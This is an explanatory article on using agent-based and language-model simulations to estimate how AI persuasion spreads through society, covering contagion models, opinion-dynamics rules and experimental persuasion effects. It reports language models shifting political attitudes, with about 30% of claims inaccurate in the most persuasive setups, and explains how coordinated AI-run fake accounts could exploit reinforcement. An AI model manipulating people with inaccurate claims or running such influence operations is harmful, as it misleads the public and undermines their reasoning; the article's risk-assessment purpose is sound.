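# Simulating how AI influence spreads through society: agent-based models and populations of language-model agents

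## What a social simulation is and why it is used to estimate AI influence

A social simulation is a computer program that represents a population as many separate individuals, lets them interact over simulated time, and records what happens to the population as a whole. Social scientists have used them for decades to study segregation, political polarisation and the spread of innovations. More recently, researchers have used them to study how far the influence of artificial intelligence (AI) systems on people's beliefs would spread through a society, and what could limit it.

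*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a structured survey of 272 experts, lists persuasion and manipulation alongside weapons development and cyber-offence as capabilities that could cause mass harm. Weapons risks are much easier to test than persuasion risks. A biological attack requires someone to choose, obtain, produce and release a pathogen. Evaluators can test such steps separately and measure how much a language model helps with each. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes assessments that measured how much AI models helped beyond ordinary internet access. These tests miss many real-world complications, but the harm depends on a small number of people and tasks, which evaluators can examine.

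AI influence on public opinion is the sum of small effects on many people, who then talk to one another and so strengthen, weaken or redirect what the AI system started. Experiments measure the initial effect on the people who interact with the system. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), for example, reports how often models succeeded in reversing an attitude through dialogue, from 82.2% for Doubao-Seed-1-8 to 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini-3-Pro. The harm the paper addresses is a large-scale shift in public attitudes, which can't be estimated from these rates alone because they leave out how many people would have such a conversation, how long the change would last and what they would pass on. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason, leaves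 open whether findings from harmless experimental settings apply to real harm.

Detecting small effects also requires large experiments. Suppose that attitudes on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, and that AI-written content moves the average reader by one point. An experiment would need roughly 10,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Even then, it would measure only the direct effect on people who read the content. A simulation takes this individual effect as an input and computes what follows once people interact.

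### The parts of an agent-based model

The usual form of social simulation is the agent-based model, in which many agents follow stated rules and interact, and the researcher observes the outcome for the whole population. An agent-based model has five defining parts.

The agents are the individuals, each with a state that can change. In a model of opinion, the state is what agent i believes at time t. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) writes this as xᵢ(t), which may be a yes or no, or a position on a continuous scale from −1 to 1. The network determines who can affect whom, for instance which accounts follow which. Exposure is what reaches an agent at each step, such as the posts that a feed displays. The update rule determines how exposure changes an agent's state. A simple rule moves the agent's opinion a tenth of the way towards the one it has just encountered.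 The measured outcome is what the modeller wants to know about the population, such as the share of believers or the distance between two camps. To study AI influence, a researcher can add agents that post machine-written messages, or make some exposures more persuasive, and compare the outcome with that of an otherwise identical run.

The best-known agent-based model, which can be run without a computer, comes from the economist Thomas Schelling's *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971). Schelling scattered 138 counters of two colours at random over a board of 13 rows and 16 columns. A counter's neighbours are the counters in the eight squares around it. A counter stays where it is if at least half of its neighbours share its colour, and otherwise moves to the nearest empty square where that condition holds. The moves continue until every counter meets the condition. The counters are the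 agents, and adjacency on the board is the network. Exposure is the mix of colours next to a counter, the update rule is the rule about staying or moving, and the measured outcome is the average share of neighbours of the same colour.

Schelling's rule never required more than an even mix of neighbours, but the colours still separated. At the start, 43 counters failed the condition, and the average share of like neighbours was 53% for one colour and 46% for the other. By the end of one run, the shares had risen to about 83% and 80%, and the number of counters with no neighbour of the other colour had risen from 13 to 54. When Schelling moved the counters in a different order from the same starting position, the colours separated even more.

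When the rule required only about a third of each counter's neighbours to be its own colour, the sorting was slight, with fewer than 1.5 like neighbours for every unlike one. When it required half, the ratio was at least four to one. Most of the change came between about 35% and 50%, so a modest difference in the individual rule produced a large difference in the collective result. The main reason for simulating influence is that opinion may behave in a similar way, in which case multiplying an average persuasion effect by the number of people exposed could give an answer that is far too high or far too low.

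### From hand-written rules to language models

Schelling first presented his work on segregation at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, in *Models of Segregation* (1969). *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) traces the later history of agent-based modelling. Cheaper computers opened the method to many more researchers, and in the 1990s and early 2000s it grew quickly and acquired its own journal and scientific association. Growth stalled from about 2010. Modellers had often chosen their agents' rules because they seemed sensible, with little link to data or existing social theory. Other teams could almost never replicate the models, and some published findings turned out to be the result of software bugs. Meanwhile, digital records of behaviour had become plentiful, and many social scientists preferred methods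 that started from them. Agent-based modelling revived in 2023, when researchers began replacing the rules with large language models.

A language-model agent is an agent whose actions or messages come from a language model. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, built a simulated town with 25 of them. Each character began as a persona, a one-paragraph description of their occupation and relationships with other characters. The program keeps a time-stamped log, in ordinary sentences, of everything the character does or perceives. When the character has to act, the program scores these memories by how recent they are, how important they are (as rated by the language model from 1 to 10) and how closely they relate to the current situation. It then puts the highest-scoring memories and a description of the character into the prompt, the text that the language model receives.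 The model's output is the character's next action or line of dialogue. Two or three times a simulated day, the program also has the model draw general conclusions from recent memories and stores them as new memories. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that including the persona description in every prompt anchors the character's behaviour.

Park and colleagues gave one character in their simulated town the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party, and no code specified how the news should travel. After two simulated days, 13 of the 25 characters knew about the party, and five of the twelve whom the host's invitation had reached turned up. When 100 human evaluators ranked characters' interview answers by how believable they were, they placed the full system above crowdworkers playing the same characters. This tested whether the behaviour looked plausible to observers. The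 experiment had no real town for comparison, so it could not show whether real townspeople would have passed on the invitation at the same rate. Language-model agents are also less transparent than Schelling's model, whose rule fits in a sentence. Their behaviour depends on billions of parameters, and it is next to impossible to establish why a given prompt produced a given reply.

### Possibility, explanation and prediction

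A simulation can serve three quite different purposes, and a model that is good for one may be poor for another.

A social simulation can show that an outcome is possible. In Schelling's model, agents with mild requirements can still become strongly separated, so strong separation alone does not prove strong prejudice. A simulation of AI influence might similarly show that a few hundred automated accounts can tip a majority under stated assumptions. One run is enough to establish that possibility, but it does not show how likely the assumptions are to hold.

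A simulation can also explain something already observed, such as a sudden swing in opinion after an event, by setting out a mechanism that would generate it. Or it can predict a quantity, such as how many points a campaign would shift opinion in a particular country. Attaching a risk threshold to an estimate of harm depends on prediction, which is the most demanding use of a model.

Modellers disagree about how far explanation can be separated from prediction. Epstein (2008), in *Why Model?*, lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model, and points out that plate tectonics explains earthquakes without predicting when or where the next one will happen. *Contra Epstein, Good Explanations Predict* (2009) replies that scientists have for centuries given heavy weight to prediction when judging explanations. The earthquake example arguably supports this reply, because plate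 tectonics implies that earthquakes will concentrate along plate boundaries, and seismologists can check that they do. An explanation of how AI influence spreads should likewise imply something observers can check, even if it can't give a figure for next year.

Epstein makes a stronger case when he defends simulation against the charge that its assumptions are doubtful. Anyone who imagines how an epidemic or a war will unfold is already using an implicit model, whose assumptions are hidden and untested for consistency. The same is true of anyone who claims that AI propaganda will overwhelm an election or that it will change nothing. A written model lets others vary each assumption and see which ones the result depends on.

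### Calibration and validation

Most models contain numbers that nobody has measured directly, such as the chance that a reader shares a post. Calibration means choosing those numbers so that the model's output fits known data. Validation means testing the calibrated model against evidence not used to build it. For example, a modeller might set the sharing probability so that simulated cascades, the trees of reshares that grow from single posts, match the sizes of those recorded on a platform in January. The modeller could then compare the model with the February cascades, which are held-out data. If the fit is poor and the modeller adjusts the model and tests it on February again, the February data has become part of the calibration, and validation requires data from another month.

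Sargent (2012), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, distinguishes this procedure, in which both parts of the data already exist, from predictive validation, in which the modeller makes a forecast and then waits to compare it with what the system does. Both contribute to what he calls operational validity, which means that the model's output is accurate enough for its intended purpose and range of conditions. A model can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. A simulation that correctly ranks two moderation policies may help a platform choose between them but be of no use to a regulator who needs the number of people affected. Validity can also depend on conditions, so a model that works for cascades of human-written posts may not work when machines write most of the posts.

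Sargent recommends deciding how accurate a model must be before building it, or very soon after starting. He also distinguishes two errors, rejecting a valid model and accepting an invalid one. He considers it especially important to keep the risk of the second small, because the people who rely on the results bear the consequences.

These standards are hard to apply to AI influence because nobody has a record of the same society with and without AI persuasion at scale, which is the most important comparison. When modellers cannot observe the system, Sargent advises them to explore the model's behaviour as thoroughly as possible and compare it with other valid models, while accepting that they usually cannot reach very high confidence. Agreement among models is weaker evidence than agreement with data, since several models may share the same mistaken assumption.

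### Several mechanisms, one pattern

A model can fit the data closely and still have the wrong mechanism. In a further experiment, Schelling replaced his rule about proportions, which kept counters from being outnumbered, with one that required each counter to have three neighbours of its own colour among the eight surrounding squares. The new rule treated neighbours of the other colour like empty squares. The finished board still looked much like the earlier one. Just over 75% of neighbours were of the same colour, and 38% of counters had no neighbour of the other colour, compared with about 40% before. Someone who saw only the final boards could not have told which rule produced which.

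Neither rule is necessarily the one at work in a real city. In Larooij and Törnberg's terms, an agent-based model offers a sufficient explanation but never a necessary one. Schelling set aside organised discrimination and income differences from the start, and thought his figures were unlikely to correspond to real-world quantities. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an entry in an online research notebook, calls the model extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation in America came about.

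Research on opinion has the same problem. For polarisation alone, Starnini and colleagues review several mechanisms. People may shift away from views they dislike, give more weight to arguments that suit them, or see opinions that an algorithm has selected. With a few adjustable parameters, models built on any of these mechanisms could plausibly reproduce the same curve of two camps drifting apart, but their predictions can differ once somebody intervenes. If the algorithm's selection drives the drift, a feed that mixes in opposing views should slow it, but if people are shifting away from views they dislike, the same feed could speed it up. A modeller can narrow the choice of mechanism by requiring one model to match several patterns at once, or by measuring directly how individuals respond to a message.

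## Mathematical models of spread: simple and complex contagion

Most models of how a message passes from person to person are based on two short algorithms. In both, each person in a network is either inactive or active, where "active" means they have shared the message or adopted the belief.

The independent cascade model, usually credited to a 2003 paper by the computer scientist David Kempe and colleagues, treats every contact as a separate chance of transmission:

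1. Choose the seeds, the people who are active at the start.
2. Give each newly active person one attempt to activate each inactive contact. An attempt succeeds with probability p.
3. Repeat step 2 with the people who have just become active.
4. Stop when a round activates nobody.

The linear threshold model goes back to the sociologist Mark Granovetter in 1978:

1. Give each person a threshold between 0 and 1, and give each of their contacts a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
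2. Choose the seeds.
3. In each round, add up the weights of every inactive person's active contacts, and activate the person if the sum reaches their threshold.
4. Stop when a round activates nobody.

In the independent cascade model, three active contacts each have a separate chance p of activating a person, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)³. This is simple contagion. In the linear threshold model, the first two contacts may have no effect and the third may activate the person. Spread that depends on such reinforcement from several sources is complex contagion. Whether reinforcement matters in this model depends on the thresholds. If a modeller draws them uniformly between 0 and 1 and gives each person's four contacts equal weight, each additional active contact activates another quarter of people, so the first matters as much as the fourth. Reinforcement becomes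 important when few people have low thresholds.

Huang (2026), in *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents*, objects that both algorithms reduce a post's content, the reader's profile and the surrounding community to a single probability. But this simplification also makes their behaviour simple enough to work out by hand.

### The reproduction number of a post

Under simple contagion, the size of a cascade depends mainly on the post's reproduction number, r, which is the average number of further shares each share produces. To calculate r, multiply the number of people who see each share by the chance that any one of them reshares it. Epidemiologists use the same quantity for diseases and call it R₀.

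Suppose that 20 people see each share and that each has a 4% chance of resharing. Then r = 20 × 0.04 = 0.8. The original post leads to 0.8 reshares on average, those lead to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 more, and so on. Counting the original, the average cascade contains

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r) = 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 posts.

If an AI system rewrites the message so that people are 20% more likely to share it, r rises to 0.96 and the average cascade to 1/(1 − 0.96) = 25 posts. An improvement of a fifth has made the average cascade five times as large. The effect is so strong because r was already close to 1, the critical point at which each share replaces itself. Further away, the same improvement achieves much less:

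| Starting r | Average cascade | r after a 20% gain | New average | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.24 | 1.32 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.96 | 25 | 400% |

Above the critical point the formula no longer applies, and a cascade can grow until it runs out of people. Cascade sizes also vary widely around the average. Even when r is 0.96, about 37% of posts get no reshares, and a few very large cascades account for much of the average.

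The formula assumes that every share reaches the same number of new people on average, that the chance of resharing stays constant, that people decide independently and that the audience never runs out. In practice, friends have overlapping audiences, so later shares reach fewer new people. The chance of resharing may also fall. *Decreasing social contagion effects in diffusion cascades* (Liang, 2021) examined the hypothesis that people's influence on one another weakens as a cascade gets deeper. Both effects would make real cascades smaller than the formula implies.

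*The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion* (Goel, Anderson and colleagues, 2016) traced about a billion cascades of news stories, videos, images and petitions on Twitter in 2011 and 2012. The average cascade contained 1.3 posts, which corresponds to an r of about 0.23 in the formula above. At that r, a 20% gain in shareability would raise the average only to about 1.38.

Some accounts are hubs with millions of followers, which makes the critical point less meaningful. On a random network, the critical point is 1/(1 + (σ/k)²) rather than exactly 1, where k is the average number of contacts and σ is the standard deviation. This is close to 1 if everyone has a similar number of contacts, but falls to 0.1 if the standard deviation is three times the average. A message that would otherwise die out may be only a step or two from a hub, which can expose many more people to it. When Goel and colleagues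 simulated simple contagion on a network of 25 million people with such hubs, an r of about 0.5 came closest to the popular cascades they had observed. They concluded that the idea of a tipping point was largely irrelevant to these events.

They also introduced structural virality, a measure of a cascade's shape equal to the average distance between all pairs of posts in the tree. If 100 people reshare directly from one account, the value is just under 2. If the same 100 people reshare one after another in a chain, it is 34. Among images and videos, even cascades of 10,000 reposts or more had a median below 3, while petitions scored between 7 and 8. Most of the reposts in the largest cascades therefore came from a few big broadcasts rather than from long chains of ordinary users. The simulation did not reproduce the full variety of shapes in the data.

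### Complex contagion on a ring

People may pass on a joke after seeing it once but want to see more than one friend join a risky protest before they do. Centola and Macy argued in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) that behaviour requiring several people's example spreads along different routes from behaviour requiring only one.

In a simple example, many people stand in a ring, and each knows the two nearest people on either side. Everyone adopts a belief once two of their four acquaintances hold it. This is a linear threshold model in which every weight is ¼ and every threshold is ½. If person 10 is the only seed, persons 8, 9, 11 and 12 each know only one believer, so the belief doesn't spread. If persons 10 and 11 are both seeds, persons 9 and 12 each know two believers and adopt. Persons 8 and 13 follow in the next round, and the belief keeps spreading by one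 person on each side per round until everyone in the ring holds it.

Under simple contagion, adding a long tie between person 12 and person 500 would create a valuable shortcut, because person 500 could start spreading the message in a distant part of the ring. Under the two-believer rule, person 500 would not adopt, because they would know only one believer. A second long tie, from person 11 to person 500, would convert person 500 but nobody else there, since person 501 would still know only one believer. A third tie, from one of the original believers to person 501, would start a new wave. Centola and Macy call a set of ties that provides this reinforcement a wide bridge. They also showed that long ties can impede spread as thresholds rise. For example, if person 12 replaces the tie to person 14 with one to person 500, person 14 knows only one believer and the wave stops on that side.

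Centola tested the idea in an experiment published in 2010. He recruited 1,528 volunteers for an online health community and randomly assigned them to networks of anonymous "health buddies". Some networks were clustered, so that a person's buddies tended to be one another's buddies, while others had random ties. Everyone within a matched pair of networks had the same number of buddies. When people joined a health forum, their buddies received a message about it. On average, about 54% of people in the clustered networks joined, compared with 38% in the random ones. If joining had spread by simple contagion, the random networks would have had the advantage, because in clustered networks more of the messages go to people who have already heard.

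Later theoretical work has narrowed the conditions under which clustering helps. In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) let people on the ring occasionally adopt after contact with one believer. In simulations with 1,000 people, replacing short ties with random long ones sped up the spread once the chance of adopting this way exceeded 0.74%. The advantage of clustering in this model thus depends on people almost never adopting after a single exposure, but empirical studies usually find that a substantial share do.

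*Diffusion of complex contagions is shaped by a trade-off* (Wan, Riedl and Lazer, 2024) models an exposure as succeeding with probability p₁ until a person has met a set number of different adopters, and with a higher probability p₂ after that, and varies both probabilities. Random ties reach more people, while clustered ties reinforce the message among fewer. Even under the conditions most favourable to clustering, clustered networks outperformed random ones by at least 5% in only 22% of the combinations tested. Their advantage shrank further when people remained influential for longer or had more contacts. Reinforcement therefore doesn't guarantee that a contagion spreads best through clustered networks.

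### More content or more accounts

Which uses of AI would matter most depends on the kind of contagion. Under simple contagion, an operator can use AI to produce more posts or more shareable ones. Twice as many posts produce twice as many shares, at least until they compete for the same audience. The benefit of making posts more shareable depends on r. A 1% increase in shareability enlarges the average cascade by about 0.3% when r is 0.23, 1% when it is 0.5 and 32% when it is 0.96. When r is below 0.5, a small percentage increase in volume therefore increases spread more than the same percentage increase in shareability. Since popular posts on Twitter relied so heavily on big broadcasts, persuading one large account to share a message may be more effective than either.

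Under complex contagion, a person's chance of adopting a message depends on how many apparently independent people endorse it. Suppose someone has a 2% chance of adopting a claim after seeing it from one account and, if they don't adopt it then, a 20% chance after seeing it from another. An operator who can pay for 1,000 exposures could show the claim once to 1,000 people and gain 20 adopters. Showing it to 500 people, each from two different accounts, would gain about 108. If the second exposure also had a 2% chance, the same plan would gain just under 20.

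On the ring, two fake accounts that befriend persons 10 and 11 are enough to start a wave that converts everyone, whereas one account converts no one, however much it posts. Language models make it cheap to run many accounts with different styles and histories, so the danger of coordinated AI accounts depends heavily on how much reinforcement matters. The choice of defence also depends on the kind of contagion. Making people less likely to reshare a false claim directly reduces simple contagion, while exposing accounts as copies of one another removes the false reinforcement that drives complex contagion.

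### True and false news on Twitter

The best-known data on how misinformation spreads come from *The spread of true and false news online* (Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, 2018). They collected about 126,000 Twitter cascades from 2006 to 2017, in which some 3 million people spread claims that six fact-checking organisations had investigated. For each cascade they measured size, depth (the number of reshares from the original post to the furthest one), maximum breadth (the largest number of users at any depth) and structural virality.

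False claims spread more than true ones by all of these measures. True claims rarely reached more than 1,000 people, while the top 1% of false cascades reached between 1,000 and 100,000. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. No true cascade went deeper than 10 steps, but a few false ones went beyond 19.

The users who spread falsehoods had fewer followers than those who spread true news, so larger audiences could not explain why falsehoods spread more. After adjusting for such differences between accounts, Vosoughi and colleagues estimated that falsehoods were 70% more likely to be retweeted than true news. Automated accounts accelerated true and false news equally, so the researchers attributed the difference to human choices. Their data end before language models could run convincing accounts, and include only claims that a fact-checker had chosen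 to investigate.

False news had larger cascades than true news, and they were also deeper and more branching. These differences in shape disappeared when Juul and Ugander compared true and false cascades of equal size (*Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size*, 2021). Larger cascades tend to be deeper and broader, so the differences in shape don't show that false news spreads by a different mechanism. If a true story and a false one had both reached 100 people, nobody could tell which was which from their patterns of spread (Stanford News, *The best way to counter fake news is to limit person-to-person spread*, 2021).

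Simple contagion would produce this result. In the earlier example, 20 people see each share and 4% of them reshare. In any cascade of five posts, 100 people see the message, four reshare it and 96 do not. Every particular tree of five posts therefore has the same probability, 0.04⁴ × 0.96⁹⁶, whether it is a star or a chain. Raising the chance of resharing makes large cascades more common but leaves the mix of shapes at each size unchanged. In the simulations in Juul's *What does who-infected-who tell us about contagion?*, cascades of equal size also look alike when they come from one model with different levels of infectiousness, but not when they come from different models.

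A moderate difference in infectiousness can produce a large difference in cascade size. If a true story had an r of 0.5, a false one that was 70% more infectious would have an r of 0.85, and its average cascade would be nearly 7 posts instead of 2.

Cascades of videos, images, news stories and petitions still differ in shape after matching by size, so the lack of a difference between true and false news is informative. It suggests that true and false news probably spread by similar mechanisms, although the comparison does not rule out that both depend on reinforcement. Ugander told Stanford News that restraining hubs or flagging long chains would slow true and false news equally. He favoured making false news less infectious, for instance by prompting people to consider accuracy before sharing.

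### Why cascades rarely reveal the mechanism

Platforms usually record who reshared a post, but researchers have to infer which exposures prompted the decision. Goel and colleagues assigned each reshare to a single earlier post. If the user hadn't credited anyone, the researchers chose the most recent share by an account the user followed, a rule that was right 79% of the time on reshares with a known source. *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion* (2024) found that the distribution of structural virality changes with the inference method. Even with perfect inference, a tree that links each reshare to only one earlier post hides reinforcement. It doesn't show whether someone needed to see a claim from three friends before resharing it or only from one.

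People also see content through recommendation algorithms and other websites, and the network does not record these exposures. Huang found that follower links could account for only 8–24% of the size of three hateful cascades on Bluesky.

Researchers with better data can plot the chance of adoption against the number of active contacts. Under simple contagion, each extra contact adds slightly less than the one before, so a curve that bends upwards looks like evidence of reinforcement. *Emergent contagion complexity* (Tang, Kaiser and colleagues, 2026) shows that differences between groups can produce the same bend. In its simulation, everyone followed simple contagion, and the network consisted of two communities with few ties between them. Each active contact had a 1% chance of converting a person in the cautious community and a 4% chance in the eager one.

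Because the message spreads more readily in the eager community, most people with many active contacts are eager, and most people with few are cautious. In the pooled data, the adoption rate at one contact is therefore not far above 1%. At six contacts, simple contagion at the cautious rate would give about 6%, but most people observed there are eager and adopt at a rate of about 22%. An analyst who did not know about the two communities would see a steep rise and infer that people needed reinforcement.

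Hébert-Dufresne, Allard and colleagues (2026), in *Simpson's paradox explains the ubiquity of nonlinear, threshold, and complex contagions*, obtained an even more misleading pattern by pooling many small groups with very different rates of transmission. Within every group the rate rose in proportion to the number of active members, but the pooled data showed a sudden, threshold-like jump. They call this a Simpson's contagion, after the statistical paradox in which a trend in a whole population disappears or reverses within its subgroups.

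Tang and colleagues also propose a way to tell the explanations apart. They fit one adoption curve to the whole population, then a mixture of two or more, and test which better predicts the behaviour of people left out of the fitting. In simulated data, a single curve predicted better when everyone followed the same complex rule, and two curves predicted better when the population followed a mixture of simple rules. The test requires a complete map of the network and a record of who was active at each moment. Nobody has yet shown that such a mixture explains a real contagion. *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy* (2025) instead classifies simulated contagions using methods from topology, the mathematics of shape.

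Random assignment avoids the problem of hidden groups. Tang and colleagues found that the false sign of reinforcement faded when they scattered cautious and eager people at random across the two communities. Centola's 2010 experiment placed its volunteers at random, so a concentration of eager people is unlikely to explain why more people joined in the clustered networks. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence of reinforcement than any observed cascade, but it only tested whether people would join a free health forum. Someone deciding whether to repeat a political claim faces different risks, and may need more reinforcement or none.

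## Putting measured AI persuasion effects into models of opinion change

Contagion models divide people into those who have adopted a belief and those who have not. Experiments on AI persuasion measure gradual change, usually as the number of points a conversation moves a person's attitude on a 100-point scale. To work out what these measurements imply for a society, a modeller needs a rule for how opinions shift by degrees as people hear from AI systems and from one another.

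### Three rules for changing opinions

The simplest rule is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. At each step, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of current opinions, including their own:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

The weight Aᵢⱼ is the confidence that person i places in person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. If someone with an opinion of 40 gives it a weight of 0.8 and gives a friend's opinion of 60 a weight of 0.2, their opinion moves to 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 60 = 44. Starnini and colleagues explain that the population always reaches consensus if a chain of influence links every person to every other. Real societies can disagree for generations, so the rule must be incomplete.

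The Friedkin–Johnsen model, from 1990, adds an attachment to one's first opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢ Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) uᵢ

Here uᵢ is person i's initial opinion, and λᵢ is their susceptibility to influence, between 0 and 1. When λᵢ is 1, the rule is the same as DeGroot's. When it is 0.5, the person in the example moves to 42, halfway between 44 and their original 40. Disagreement can last because everyone's initial opinion keeps pulling them back.

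Bounded confidence models explain lasting disagreement differently. In these models, people listen only to those whose opinions lie within a distance ε of their own. In the Hegselmann–Krause version, everyone moves at once to the average of all the opinions within that distance. In the Deffuant version, two random people meet and, if they are close enough, each moves a fraction μ of the way towards the other:

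xᵢ(t+1) = xᵢ(t) + μ[xⱼ(t) − xᵢ(t)]

Suppose opinions start evenly spread over a 100-point scale in a large population where anyone can hear from anyone else. The Hegselmann–Krause version produces consensus once ε exceeds about 20 points, whereas the Deffuant version needs 50. Below these thresholds, people settle into separate camps that no longer influence one another. An ε of 30 points therefore produces consensus in the Hegselmann–Krause version but separate camps in the Deffuant version.

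### Adding a source that never moves

Modellers can represent an AI system as an agent that influences people but gives its own opinion a weight of 1, so its opinion never changes. A 1968 model by Michael Taylor already included outside communication sources with fixed positions. Physicists who study opinion call such agents zealots.

The three rules predict very different effects. In the table below, everyone starts at 50 and the AI source argues for 100. Each week, everyone who listens to the AI source gives it a weight of 0.01 and divides the rest among people.

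| Rule | After one week | After a year | In the long run | After the source falls silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 50.5 | 70.4 | 100 | Opinions stay where they are |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, λ = 0.8 | 50.4 | 51.9 | 51.9 | Opinions return to 50 |
| Bounded confidence, ε = 20 | 50 | 50 | 50 | Nothing to reverse |

Under the DeGroot rule, the gap between the public and the source shrinks by 1% a week until it disappears. A smaller weight slows this but doesn't prevent it, because nothing pulls opinion in the other direction. If a second source argues for 0, the average settles at a point that depends on the two sources' relative weights. If the first source had twice the weight of the second, the average would settle at 67, however small both weights were.

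Under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule, the shift stops growing when the pull of the source balances the pull of people's first opinions. If everyone has the same λ, the same first opinion u and the same weight w for a source at s, the final shift is

λw(s − u) / (1 − λ + λw) = (0.8 × 0.01 × 50) / (0.2 + 0.008) ≈ 1.9 points.

If λ were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the same source would move people by about 25 points. A modeller who knew exactly how persuasive the AI is but had to guess how firmly people hold their first opinions could still misestimate the shift by a factor of 13.

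Under bounded confidence, a source at 100 has no effect on people at 50, but a source at 65 draws them all the way to 65. The most effective propaganda in this model is only slightly more extreme than its audience. In a population with a spread of opinions, a source at 100 can pull people above 80 away from the middle, splitting the public instead of shifting it as a whole.

Whether bounded confidence protects against extreme sources also depends on details of the model. Starnini and colleagues describe a 2010 variant in which some pairs of people push each other's opinions apart. The whole population eventually agreed with an outside signal even when ε was small, which does not happen in the original Deffuant model. Presumably the repulsion keeps moving people's opinions along the scale until they come within range of the signal.

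A measured persuasion effect enters these equations through the weight. If one conversation moves someone from 50 to 54 when the AI argues for 100, the person has moved 4 of the 50 points toward the AI's position, so the weight is 0.08. One such conversation every ten weeks gives an average weight of 0.008 a week, close to the 0.01 in the table.

### What the experiments measured

The largest source of measured AI persuasion effects is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Its three experiments covered 707 issues and had 76,977 participants in the UK, counting people again if they took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, then rated their agreement again. These conversations lasted nine minutes on average.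 A control group had no persuasive conversation.

The effect depended heavily on the model and its instructions. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved people by 8.6 points, and the March 2025 version by 11.8. Hackenburg and colleagues thought the two versions were the same size and attributed the difference to the developer's later training. Across the experiments, a basic instruction to be persuasive produced an effect of 8.3 points, and telling models to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it to 10.6. Personalising the arguments added only about 0.4 points. For the most persuasive combinations of model, training, instructions and personalisation, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. About 30% of the factual claims in those conversations were inaccurate. The effect size to use in a simulation therefore depends on whether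 it represents a standard chatbot or a campaign that does everything it can to persuade.

A month later, the researchers recontacted participants from the first experiment. The table shows the effects of two rounds of conversations with GPT-4o and of a 200-word message it wrote.

| Treatment | Immediate effect | Effect after one month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation, first round | 8.80 | 3.17 | 36% |
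| Conversation, second round | 8.99 | 3.75 | 42% |
| Written message, first round | 6.05 | 3.00 | 50% |

The immediate effect of conversation was almost 3 points larger than that of the message, but after a month the two effects were nearly equal. The one-month estimate for the message is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 4.5 points), so a real difference may remain. Still, a modeller who used only the immediate effects would treat a conversation as about one and a half times as persuasive as a message, and there is little reason in the follow-up results to expect that ratio to last.

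Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran similar experiments before three national elections, reported in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*. Waldron (2026) summarises the main results in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, from Cornell University. Among more than 2,300 Americans, two months before the 2024 presidential election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada (1,530 participants) and Poland (2,118), chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. Familiarity with the candidates may partly explain the smaller effects in the United States. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about, and most Americans already had a view of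 Trump in 2024.

Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later. For every point that someone's candidate preference had moved during the conversation, an average of 0.34 points remained. If the 16% who did not return had reverted completely, the figure would be 0.25. A direct comparison of the groups at follow-up put the remaining effect at 26% of the original, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero.

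The direct comparison keeps the benefit of random assignment but has little statistical power. When Lin and colleagues simulated 400 combinations of effect size, persistence and sample size, it typically detected a lasting effect in 41% of them, compared with 85% for their preferred method, which relates each person's later change to their immediate change. Because the preferred method is correlational, it would also count a lasting change that had some other cause. Lin and colleagues consider this very unlikely because only about eight minutes of conversation separated the first two ratings. The British experiment compared groups directly and found that somewhat more than a third of the effect of conversation remained, so the estimate of about one third has reasonable support for one conversation after one month.

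Some of the harm that modellers want to estimate concerns votes, so they must also convert changes in opinion into changes in votes. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, participants were 2.1 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, and after talking to the pro-Trump chatbot, they were 1.4 points more likely to say they would vote for Trump. An opinion model that outputs an average position on a scale does not provide these numbers, because a 4-point shift on the scale changes a person's vote only if they are close to switching.

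The relevant input also depends on what the AI messages replace. If a campaign uses chatbots instead of human persuaders, it is the difference between their effects. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found almost no average difference between language models and humans (0.02 standard deviations), although the results varied widely between studies. Those studies used models from GPT-3 to Claude Sonnet 3.7. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested seven newer models in two survey experiments and found that they changed attitudes more than standard human-made campaign advertisements did. The two results are compatible because an advertisement is a weaker comparison than a person who can reply.

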